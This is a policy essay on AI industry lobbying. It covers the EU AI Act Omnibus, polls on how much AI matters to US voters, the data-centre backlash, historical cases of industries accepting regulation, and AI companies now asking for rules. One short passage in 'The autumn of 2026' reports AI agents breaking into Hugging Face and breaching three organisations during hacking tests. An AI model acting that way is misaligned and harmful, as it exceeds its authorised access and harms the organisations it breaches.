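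Corporate Europe Observatory has published two figures for the share of senior Commission officials' AI meetings in 2023 that were with industry. *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) put it at 86 percent that December, and the group reported 78 percent in an article the following March. The later figure could draw on data from the whole year, which may explain the difference. By either figure, industry had at least three meetings for every one that other groups had.

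Comparing the number of meetings across years is riskier because in December 2024 the Commission began requiring more than 1,400 officials to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* counts 27,523 meetings since then, more than in the entire previous five-year term, but the increase is partly due to the new rule and may not reflect more lobbying. The rule has less effect on each group's share of meetings. LobbyControl cites a Table.Media finding that nonprofits' share of meetings with commissioners' close advisers fell from 22 percent under the previous Commission to 16 percent under the current one.

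While preparing the Omnibus, the Commission also held five workshops that it called "reality checks". Of the 138 participants, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations. It makes sense to ask companies which rules are hard to follow, but they are unlikely to volunteer which rules protect other people. The Commission did not do a full impact assessment, which might have corrected for this. Eva Simon of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe criticises that omission in *The Digital Omnibus*, and a lawyer at Bird & Bird told Armangau it could provoke resistance in the Parliament.

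### Would the EU have delayed the rules anyway?

The Commission had practical grounds for a delay because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The Parliament gave this as a reason for postponement in its amendments, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026). Without standards, a careful company could have spent a lot of money and still not known whether it had complied.

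Many national governments weren't ready either and missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Hanane Taidi, who represents companies that test products for compliance, told Armangau that governments could not approve the testing bodies until those authorities existed. Her members earn money from such tests, so they had no obvious reason to invent an excuse for delay.

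These two problems could explain the postponement even if no company had lobbied for it, although companies help write the standards and may have delayed them. Neither problem explains why the Commission wanted to delete the registration duty, because a company that decides its system isn't high-risk doesn't need a technical standard to record that decision in a public database.

A broader political change explains more of the package. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published a report on Europe's competitiveness for the Commission. LobbyControl says the report singled out the AI Act and data protection for deregulation. That November, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution", and the Commission has since proposed ten omnibus packages on subjects from farming to chemicals and defence. AI companies had little reason to lobby for most of these, so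 the Omnibus was part of a wider push than their own campaign.

But companies quickly made use of the new agenda. Less than two weeks after Draghi's report, Meta coordinated an open letter, "EU needs AI", which was presented as the voice of European business. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. Business groups in other industries were also asking for deregulation, so competitiveness and lobbying are not entirely separate explanations.

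The same is true of pressure from Washington. In February 2025 Meta's Joel Kaplan said that the company would ask President Trump for help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it. The Trump administration then pressed the EU to relax its digital rules and linked those rules to tariffs. Officials who gave in may have been protecting European exporters, but companies had helped bring about the tariff threat. If Washington had been able to dictate the result, the EU would probably have relaxed the duties on general-purpose models first, because most of the developers they bind are American. Instead, it relaxed rules that also apply to European banks, employers and manufacturers.

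Lobbying therefore looks more important for some details of the Omnibus than for the delay. The registration proposal came closest to capture, because it would have removed a public check on companies' own judgments and was not needed to solve the practical problems. If lawmakers did keep the duty to register, the Parliament and the Council corrected the Commission's proposal. The delay is harder to call capture. It leaves job applicants and borrowers without the Act's protections for longer, but the rules might have protected them poorly without standards or enforcement authorities.

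### What the Commission can now do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and tell a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €100 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €3 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Developers of models that were already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

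The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office more enforcement work. The office now supervises many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. National authorities still supervise AI in areas such as policing and banking. This should make it harder for a company to benefit from a weak or friendly national regulator, but it also lets a company, or the US government, concentrate its pressure on the Commission.

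The Commission has reportedly given way to such pressure in another case. According to LobbyControl, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen intervened in March 2026 to postpone a €1 billion fine on Google under a different digital law, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. Companies that failed to get the duties on general-purpose models removed could still try to stop the Commission from enforcing them, and a decision not to open a case attracts much less attention than a vote to change the law.

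## Does public concern reduce industry's influence?

AI companies have lost many local fights over data centres because of public concern. But by early December 2026, that concern had not produced a federal law limiting what they may train or release. Polls suggest one reason for the difference is that few Americans choose candidates mainly over AI, although most are uneasy about it and want rules for it.

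### Opinion, support for rules, and salience

A poll can measure what people think of AI, whether they want the government to restrain it, or how much the issue affects their vote, which is called salience. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics depends on salience, but campaigners often cite polls on opinion or support for rules as if they measured it.

Opinion of AI has worsened. In December 2025, 63 percent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about it, up seven points in two years, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The next month, Blue Rose Research (2026) found 39 percent pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 18 percent optimistic. In an NBC News poll at the start of March, 57 percent said the risks outweighed the benefits and 34 percent said the opposite, as Newsmax reported in *Voters Uneasy on AI, Distrust Both Parties* (2026).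 In the November exit polls, most voters, reportedly about two-thirds, expected AI to do more harm than good. Because these pollsters asked different questions, only the two Fox results show a trend.

People are more optimistic about AI in some areas than in others. In a survey from February and March 2026 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 57 percent expected AI to help medical research over the next ten years and 16 percent expected harm. For the US economy, 19 percent expected a positive effect and 38 percent a negative one.

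Most people support AI rules when asked about them in general terms. In the Fox poll, eight in ten preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that early in 2026, 81 percent said it was essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. In October, only about four in ten wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with eight in ten for the cost of living, according to AP's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. The October question asked about priorities, so the lower figure doesn't mean support had halved.

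### Why salience can be 1 percent or 56 percent

In May 2026, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in their own words. Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters in June to choose from a list, and Navigator Research (2026) let them pick five issues in December 2025. Pew Research Center asked voters to rate 16 issues one at a time (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026).

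Two polls from the election seem to contradict each other. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

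| Date | Pollster | What voters had to do | Result for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Navigator Research | Pick five priorities from a list | 7% |
| January 2026 | Blue Rose Research | Judge the importance of 39 issues | 29th, but the biggest rise in a year |
| May 2026 | Napolitan News Service | Name one issue in their own words | Not among the 12 answers listed |
| June 2026 | Echelon Insights | Choose the two biggest issues from a list | 1% put it first, 4% first or second |
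| October 2026 | Pew Research Center | Rate each of 16 issues | 44% "very important", 11th of 16 |
| November 2026 | Cygnal, in Mills | Say what drove their vote | 1%, last |
| November 2026 | NBC, in Nazzaro and Frazin | Say how much data centres mattered | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |

An open-ended survey question counts only people who already have the issue in mind and rank it first. A prompted question reminds respondents of the issue, and if they rate issues one at a time, they can call as many important as they like. Adding up Pew's percentages shows that the average voter called about eight of the 16 issues "very important".

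Polls on immigration show the same effect. Seven percent of respondents named immigration when Napolitan asked for one answer, 44 percent named it when AP-NORC's *2026: The public's priorities and expectations* (2025) allowed up to five, and 59 percent told Pew it was very important. The polls were months apart and covered slightly different groups, but the different questions probably account for most of the gap.

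The share of Navigator respondents who picked AI as one of their five issues reportedly rose from 7 to 21 percent in a later wave. That would be a fast rise, but it would only take AI from far below the average issue to roughly level with it. Navigator's December list had 22 issues, so if everyone picked five, the average issue would get about 23 percent.

A politician can reasonably pay attention to both kinds of number. Someone who ranks AI eighth won't switch parties over it, but may still be receptive to an advertisement about it. Pew found that 61 percent of voters dislike leaders who support building data centres nearby, and only 8 percent like such leaders. Sherrod Brown, who beat Senator Jon Husted in Ohio, spent millions on advertisements calling Husted "the face of data centers", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026).

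His win is still weak evidence that the issue decided votes. In a survey that August, people who opposed local data centres favoured Democratic House candidates by 48 to 25 percent, and the link held after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the researchers describe this as an association in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Some people may have turned against data centres because the candidates they already liked did. One investment analyst told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump. The exit poll in CBS News (2026) suggests otherwise, since about six in ten voters said Trump was a factor, and voters most often chose the economy when they had to pick one issue.

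### Does anger at data centres extend to AI models?

Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the NBC question as covering "AI and data centers", but Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers". If the NBC question was only about data centres, its 56 percent result is weak evidence of how many voters would reward a limit on training or releasing models. The similar CBS result may not be independent confirmation, because the networks shared one voter poll in 2025, according to CBS News (2025).

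Desjardins and Anderson report in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* that opposition to data centres grew from 49 percent early in 2026 to 61 percent by summer. In the exit poll, 76 percent said they would oppose one in their community. Asked in the August survey to explain their opposition, 28 percent of people mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale use.

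The reasons people give for opposing data centres may understate the connection to their concerns about AI. CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help are more open to them. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls the buildings a "convenient proxy" for wider debates about the future. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek webinar that voters felt the world was moving beyond their control, rather than being angry about one specific thing AI was doing.

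A general grievance like this could help a bill that promises to be tough on AI companies, but lawmakers could also respond to it without limiting frontier models.

### Comparing the four cases

If quiet politics explains the industry's influence, companies should have done best when few voters cared and officials made decisions out of public view. The table compares the main decisions in the four cases. There are no comparable polls for California in 2024 or for the EU, so those salience entries are judgments.

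| Decision | Salience | Visibility of the decision | What most of the industry wanted | What it got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Low | Public votes, then a governor's private deliberation | A veto | A veto, then a weaker law a year later |
| Override of state AI laws, 2025–26 | Low, then rising | High, including a recorded Senate vote | A federal law displacing state ones | No law, though some states held back |
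| Super PACs, 2026 | Rising | High for elections, low for candidates' AI positions | Allies in Congress and fewer sponsors of strict bills | Wins mostly in safe seats |
| EU duties on general-purpose models, 2023 | Probably low | Low, in closed talks | No statutory duties | Fewer duties, but binding ones |
| EU amendments, 2026 | Probably low | Low for most provisions | Later high-risk rules and lighter model duties | Later high-risk rules only |

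The veto of SB 1047, the EU's closed talks in 2023 and its delay of the high-risk rules all fit the theory well. The local votes on data centres are the clearest example of companies losing in public.

The theory explains the 2025 moratorium less well. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, five months before a Navigator poll found that only 7 percent of voters named AI among their top five priorities. The opposition came largely from state officials and organised groups, who could follow the issue whether or not voters did. The theory also doesn't explain why the EU left its duties on general-purpose models unchanged, since hardly any voters would have noticed a higher computing threshold.

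Veto points explain some of these results at least as well as public concern does. The industry won in California, where it needed only a single veto, and lost in Congress, where it needed a majority. But veto points can't explain everything, because the industry also got the EU to pass a delay. Five decisions are too few to separate the two explanations, especially since the EU had its own reason to delay: the technical standards were late.

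The preemption fight offers a slightly better test because the industry wanted much the same thing throughout. It failed to get a law both when public concern was low and when it was higher. The safety duties proposed alongside preemption grew from none in the 2025 moratorium to audits and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. Rising public concern may have improved the proposed terms, but none of them were enacted.

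### The autumn of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, Anadolu Agency reported. These breaches, an election months away and growing opposition to data centres should have made it unusually hard for companies to resist binding rules.

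On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

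The next day Reuters reported that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The inquiry is potentially more serious than the Accord, because the FTC can take companies to court. But the agency enforces existing law and can't set up a licensing system for frontier models by itself. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

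The two could reinforce each other. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a developer that advertised its compliance with the Accord and then ignored it. That would depend on whether the agency was willing, and in July it had proposed to declare some state AI laws invalid.

Members of Congress proposed stronger measures, including the Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and the Sanders and Casar bills to ban superintelligence. None had become law by early December. California enacted its framework for independent auditing in September, but legislators there had been working on AI safety since before the break-ins.

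The immediate federal response was mostly symbolic. It's too early to conclude that public concern can't produce binding limits, because the Congress elected in November doesn't meet until January. The industry's opponents also read the election results as a mandate. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Casar calling them an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

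Washington acted faster on chips. Lau and colleagues recount that within four weeks of the first report on the Nvidia scandal on 29 October, the Commerce Department had issued its interim rule on overseas data centres and added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Commerce already had the authority to do both. Congress has not yet given any agency clear power to stop the release of a dangerous model, so an official who wanted to respond to the July break-in had fewer options. The chip measures were also easier to defend politically because of China, and they did not limit what American developers could build.

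### When attention moves on

Texas shows how a politician can satisfy public anger without changing much. Governor Greg Abbott, who had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing new data centre permits. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found Texas was still issuing some, after which the state shut down its automatic permit system. Most voters would never have checked whether the permits had stopped. Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had said his pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium.

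Rules for frontier models would be much harder for outsiders to check. Someone has to define which models the rules cover, what an auditor may inspect and when a risk is serious enough to stop a release. Voters have given officials little guidance on these questions. In the Fox poll, 28 percent said the technology industry should oversee AI, 26 percent chose state governments and 24 percent chose Congress. In July, 51 percent of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, according to Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026). A politician could therefore support "AI safety" in public and accept the industry's definitions in committee without disappointing many voters.

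The EU offers partial evidence that industry's influence returns at this stage. Two years after negotiators agreed the AI Act, the Commission proposed delaying its high-risk rules but left the duties on general-purpose models alone. Those duties had already taken effect, while the high-risk rules had not, so companies may find it easier to postpone a rule than to remove one already in force.

Some of the obstacles in Washington come from Congress itself rather than from companies. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, declined to rule out a select panel on AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. If they succeed, AI bills will go through several committees, and companies will have more hearings and drafting sessions in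 which to press for changes that few voters will notice.

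## When have other industries stopped opposing restraint?

In at least four cases, companies in other industries came to support the kind of rules they had long opposed. Chemical producers backed a global phase-out of gases that destroy the ozone layer, carmakers accepted federal emission standards, chemical companies supported a stronger US chemicals law, and the tobacco company Philip Morris asked the government to regulate cigarettes. In each case, the companies had reason to expect some regulation whatever they did, and they got something in return for their support. Oil and coal companies mostly continued to oppose regulation.

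### DuPont gives up a product

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light.

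DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it urged Congress and federal agencies to wait two or three years (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Its customers acted sooner, starting with Johnson Wax, which announced in 1975 that it would take CFCs out of its spray cans. Other consumer goods companies followed, and federal agencies then proposed to phase out non-essential aerosol uses. American CFC producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market and had more factories than they needed. European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans because their governments rejected the American approach.

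In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate other uses of chlorofluorocarbons, and DuPont helped found a trade association to oppose the proposal. The pressure soon eased because new scientific reports put the expected ozone loss at 2 to 4 percent instead of 10 to 15 percent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont then stopped funding its search for substitutes.

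British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next summer, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit, which it preferred to a stricter American law. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC production by around the end of the century.

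In March 1988, a scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

It did not yet have substitutes on sale for most uses. Its chemists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Producers expected to charge five to ten times as much for substitutes as for the main CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were freely available. A global limit on CFCs would remove this obstacle. Frieherr's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes the race to find replacements after the international agreement.

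Higher prices for CFC substitutes could more than make up for lower sales. Suppose a company sells 100 million pounds of a CFC at $1 a pound and makes a 5 percent profit, or $5 million. If customers buy only 40 million pounds of a substitute at $5 a pound, and the company makes a 10 percent profit, it earns $20 million. Customers could bear the increase because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

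### Was it profit, science or fear of regulation?

DuPont's executives credited the science for the 1988 decision. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effect the week it was made. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the company had understood the commercial case since 1986. They conclude that the treaty needed economic incentives, scientific knowledge and political pressure together. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes another DuPont manager as saying that in his industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

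According to Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, the CFC patents expired in the 1940s. That was four decades too early to explain DuPont's shift towards replacing CFCs, though some observers suspected that expiring patents were the reason. Smith also rules out a change of management as the cause.

Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) puts more weight on the regulation that companies expected than on any plan to profit from substitutes. Robert Falkner's *Business Power and Conflict in International Environmental Politics* (2008) emphasises conflicts between businesses, such as those between CFC producers and the companies that used CFCs.

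The timing suggests that expected regulation, rather than profit, triggered DuPont's change of position on CFCs. CFCs had been only marginally profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont had known of possible substitutes for about as long. If profit had been enough to change its position, it could have asked for a global limit in 1980. Instead it organised against regulation, and changed course after the ozone hole made strict American rules look likely. The prospect of profit probably explains why it then asked for a phase-out rather than fighting for a few more years of sales.

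DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. DuPont also lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business when electronics companies, which had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning the boards.

### Carmakers and chemical companies look to Washington

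California required exhaust controls on new cars from the 1966 model year, before the federal government did, and other states were considering rules too. Carmakers had resisted pollution controls, but Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argue in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985) that the threat of inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws led the industry to support federal laws.

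Congress authorised federal vehicle emission standards in 1965, and two years later it barred every state except California from setting its own. Carmakers had lobbied against the exception. Engel's *Harnessing the Benefits of Dynamic Federalism in Environmental Law* explains that Congress later let other states choose between the federal and Californian rules. A carmaker therefore faces at most two standards, while states can still go beyond the federal minimum.

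The bargain did not protect the industry for long. In 1970 Congress required cuts of about 90 percent in the main pollutants from new cars within a few years. Carmakers had supported a federal standard but not a strict one, and they opposed the deadlines and won several delays.

States can also want federal rules. Johnston (2014) argues in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* that older, heavily developed states were already moving toward pollution control and gained a competitive advantage when federal minimum standards also bound less developed states. If he is right, the industry's change of position was only part of the reason Congress acted.

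Chemical companies made a similar bargain half a century later. Industry had already helped shape the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, told a senior colleague to work with Congress and the EPA on the drafts, and according to Maxwell and Briscoe, he thought the law was "a lot better than it would have been" if the industry had simply fought it. The act proved hard to use. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, and for many years the agency made little effort to restrict other existing chemicals under the act.

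States such as California, Washington and Maine filled some of the gap with their own restrictions. Large retailers also began asking suppliers to remove certain chemicals from their products. By the 2010s the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, was supporting reform, and Congress passed it in 2016 with large majorities from both parties. The EPA now has to make a safety decision on each new chemical before companies can produce it, and to review the chemicals already in use.

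The industry obtained some preemption in exchange. Once the EPA has set the scope of a full evaluation of a high-priority chemical, states generally cannot add restrictions on it until the agency finishes, which can take three years or more. If the EPA then regulates the chemical or finds it safe, states usually cannot set different limits on the uses the agency examined. But many older state restrictions survived, and states can still act on chemicals the EPA has not taken up. The 2025 proposal for a moratorium on state AI laws did not tie its limits on states to action by a federal agency.

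### Philip Morris asks for regulation

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, and other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Philip Morris had decided to support FDA regulation before the ruling. Barker (2009), in *Thank You for Regulating*, dates the first evidence of this change to February 2000.

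Philip Morris suffered heavy losses in the 1990s. In 1998 it and the other three largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion. Philip Morris's market value fell by $83 billion in 1998 and 1999. Fortune magazine ranked it the second most admired company in America in 1990, but 147th in 1997.

The settlement also opened the company's internal documents to researchers. McDaniel and Malone, in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), retrieved more than 18,000 and used about 3,000. They concluded that Philip Morris supported regulation mainly to repair its poor image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. In the company's 2001 poll, the share of adults with an unfavourable opinion of it fell from 50 to 35 percent when they knew it supported FDA regulation. Executives also thought some regulation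 was inevitable, and expected better terms from the Republican Congress of the time than from a later Democratic one.

These documents are better evidence of motive than DuPont's public statements, because executives did not write them for the public. But most date from 2000 and 2001, so they reveal less about why the company later accepted a tougher bill.

Philip Morris's lawyers drafted model bills on what the FDA should be allowed to do. The company did not want the agency to be able to eliminate nicotine or make cigarettes taste unappealing. It also insisted on keeping a provision of a 1965 law that stopped states from requiring their own warning labels and that courts had interpreted as blocking some lawsuits. When a senator's staff proposed repealing the provision, Philip Morris's chief lobbyist told them the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill.

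Philip Morris's largest competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the legislation. They thought tighter limits on advertising would make it harder for their brands to take customers from Marlboro. A Reynolds spokesman called the bill the most anti-competitive in decades, according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. Philip Morris told Investor's Business Daily that the bill would create a level playing field. Barker notes that less advertising would probably also shrink the whole cigarette market, and finds the split in the industry hard to explain.

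The competitors' opposition also helped Philip Morris in another way. McDaniel and Malone quote a company lawyer who told a member of Congress that their opposition would keep the effort from looking "pro-tobacco".

According to *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009), the tobacco law Congress passed in 2009 allowed the FDA to order companies to reduce nicotine, but not to remove it entirely or to ban cigarettes. States lost the power to set most product standards but regained power over tobacco advertising. The law also required large graphic warnings on packets, which Philip Morris had opposed in 2001. Glantz and colleagues feared that Philip Morris would benefit from the appearance of government approval.

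Even after the law passed, cigarette companies sued over the graphic warnings, and an appeals court struck the warnings down in 2012. The FDA issued new ones in 2020, but litigation was still delaying them at the end of 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

### Why oil and coal companies kept fighting

In the 1990s the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal, car and other companies, campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol. This climate treaty set emission limits for rich countries but not for China or India, so American companies could argue that their foreign competitors would escape the cost.

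In 2007 the oil companies BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips joined a coalition that called for a national cap on US greenhouse gas emissions. In June 2009 the House passed a bill to create one, by 219 votes to 212. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, helped organise rallies against the bill, and the Senate never voted on it. BP and ConocoPhillips left the coalition early in 2010, as the bill's prospects faded.

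Companies can also support a rule they do not expect to become law. ExxonMobil said for years that it favoured a carbon tax. In 2021 Greenpeace secretly filmed one of its lobbyists saying that the tax would not happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil replied that his comments did not represent its position.

Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would be harder than ozone policy. A few large chemical companies could expect to profit from the end of CFCs, while the cost was spread thinly over everyone who bought a refrigerator or an air conditioner. Climate policy instead imposes costs on a few powerful industries and benefits billions of people, and Olson expected companies to out-organise the public in that situation.

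### Which conditions seem to matter

Five conditions could explain why some companies stopped resisting: they had a profitable substitute to sell, the rule would cost their rivals more, they expected worse rules if they refused, they faced large claims for damages, or the rule would also bind foreign competitors. The table's entries for each case are judgments, and some are open to argument.

| Condition | CFCs | Cars | Chemicals | Tobacco | Fossil fuels |
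| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profitable substitute | Expected, but not ready | Not needed | For some chemicals | Hoped for, in less risky products | Rarely for the same companies |
| Higher costs for rivals | Yes, for small producers | Little sign of it | Possibly, for small firms | Probably, for smaller brands | Yes, between coal and gas |
| Threat of worse rules | Yes, from the EPA | Yes, from states | Yes, from states | Yes, from later Congresses | Only at times |
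| Liability | Little sign of it | Little | Some | Very large | Weak for most of the period |
| Foreign competitors bound | Yes, by treaty | Yes, on US sales | Mostly, on US sales | Yes, on US sales | Mostly not |

The threat of worse rules is the only condition clearly present in all four cases where companies changed position, but that does not show that it caused the change. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and there are only five cases to compare. The conditions also overlap, since a company that fears lawsuits may want regulation partly to limit them. And four of the cases are included because the industry changed its position. A proper test would start from a list of industries that faced a serious threat of regulation and compare those that gave way with those that fought to the end.

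Comparing companies within an industry is more informative, because they faced the same science and much of the same politics. Philip Morris, Reynolds and Lorillard all faced lawsuits and a hostile public, but only Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the FDA bill. This suggests that pressure alone was not enough and that market position mattered too, although Philip Morris also had its damaged image to consider. European CFC producers, whose governments had not threatened them with rules like the EPA's, were slower than DuPont to accept limits.

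Maxwell and Briscoe conclude from such differences that campaigners can look for companies that would gain from a rule and form "coalitions of the green and the greedy" with them. More recently, BP, Shell and ExxonMobil urged the first Trump administration to keep federal limits on methane leaks from oil and gas wells, while many smaller producers wanted the limits removed. The large companies could afford the repairs more easily and could sell some of the gas they saved.

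A company may also accept a law because it expects weak enforcement. Barker compares Philip Morris to the American railways of the 1880s, which came to favour a federal regulator after their own attempts to end price wars failed. He relies on the historian Gabriel Kolko, whose account was controversial when it appeared. One railway president said that any bill would produce the desired results "in the hands of the right men". If companies think this way, those that stop openly opposing a law may only have shifted their efforts from the legislature to the agency that enforces it.

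### Rules on making a product and limits on selling it

Most of these companies accepted rules about how they made or sold a product but could keep selling it. Carmakers fitted emission controls and went on selling cars. Chemical companies could lose the right to sell individual chemicals but not their whole business. The 2009 tobacco law explicitly protected cigarettes from a ban.

The same companies resisted when governments tried to remove a product. In 2022 the FDA proposed to ban menthol cigarettes and received about 175,000 comments, 97 percent of them form letters against the ban, according to a Rutgers University study described in The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026). Nearly half of the letters used the same language as campaigns by Reynolds or Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris. The Biden administration then backed away from the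 ban. The letters may not have been the reason, but Altria's support for regulation clearly did not extend to this limit on what it could sell.

Carmakers behaved similarly over California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. Their main trade association supported Congress's 2025 vote to cancel the federal permission California needed. Electric cars were an available substitute, but many manufacturers earned less from them than from petrol cars.

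CFCs are therefore the only case here in which a leading company agreed to give up a major product entirely, and it expected to sell the replacement to many of the same customers. A halt on frontier AI would also limit the product itself. Safety plans, audits and incident reports leave a developer free to build and sell more capable models, so a company's support for those measures is weak evidence that it would accept a halt.

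Governments have also imposed limits that an industry never accepted. Glantz and colleagues describe how Congress banned smoking on flights of up to two hours in 1988, extended the ban to flights of up to six hours in 1989, and covered all flights to and from the United States in 2000, despite vehement opposition from tobacco companies. The ban restricted where people could smoke but left cigarettes on sale elsewhere. It also had the support of flight attendants, who breathed the smoke at work.

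## Why do some AI companies now ask for regulation?

In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers asked for limits on their own industry. Anthropic proposed a law that would let the US government block dangerous models, and OpenAI, which had resisted regulation, called for mandatory national rules. Some competitors said the two companies were trying to capture the government. Anthropic supports stricter provisions than a company seeking only weak rules would want, though some of them would also hurt its rivals. OpenAI's change of position is too recent and general to judge.

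### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which mostly require disclosure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created a lot of useless work. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. If a company fixes its requirements too early, he writes, the ones that turn out not to matter much can take up 95 percent of its compliance effort. He says this is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047.

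By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for stricter rules. Under Anthropic's proposal, outside experts would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Anthropic later gave lawmakers a draft bill. According to Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the bill defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 had set its damage threshold at $500 million.

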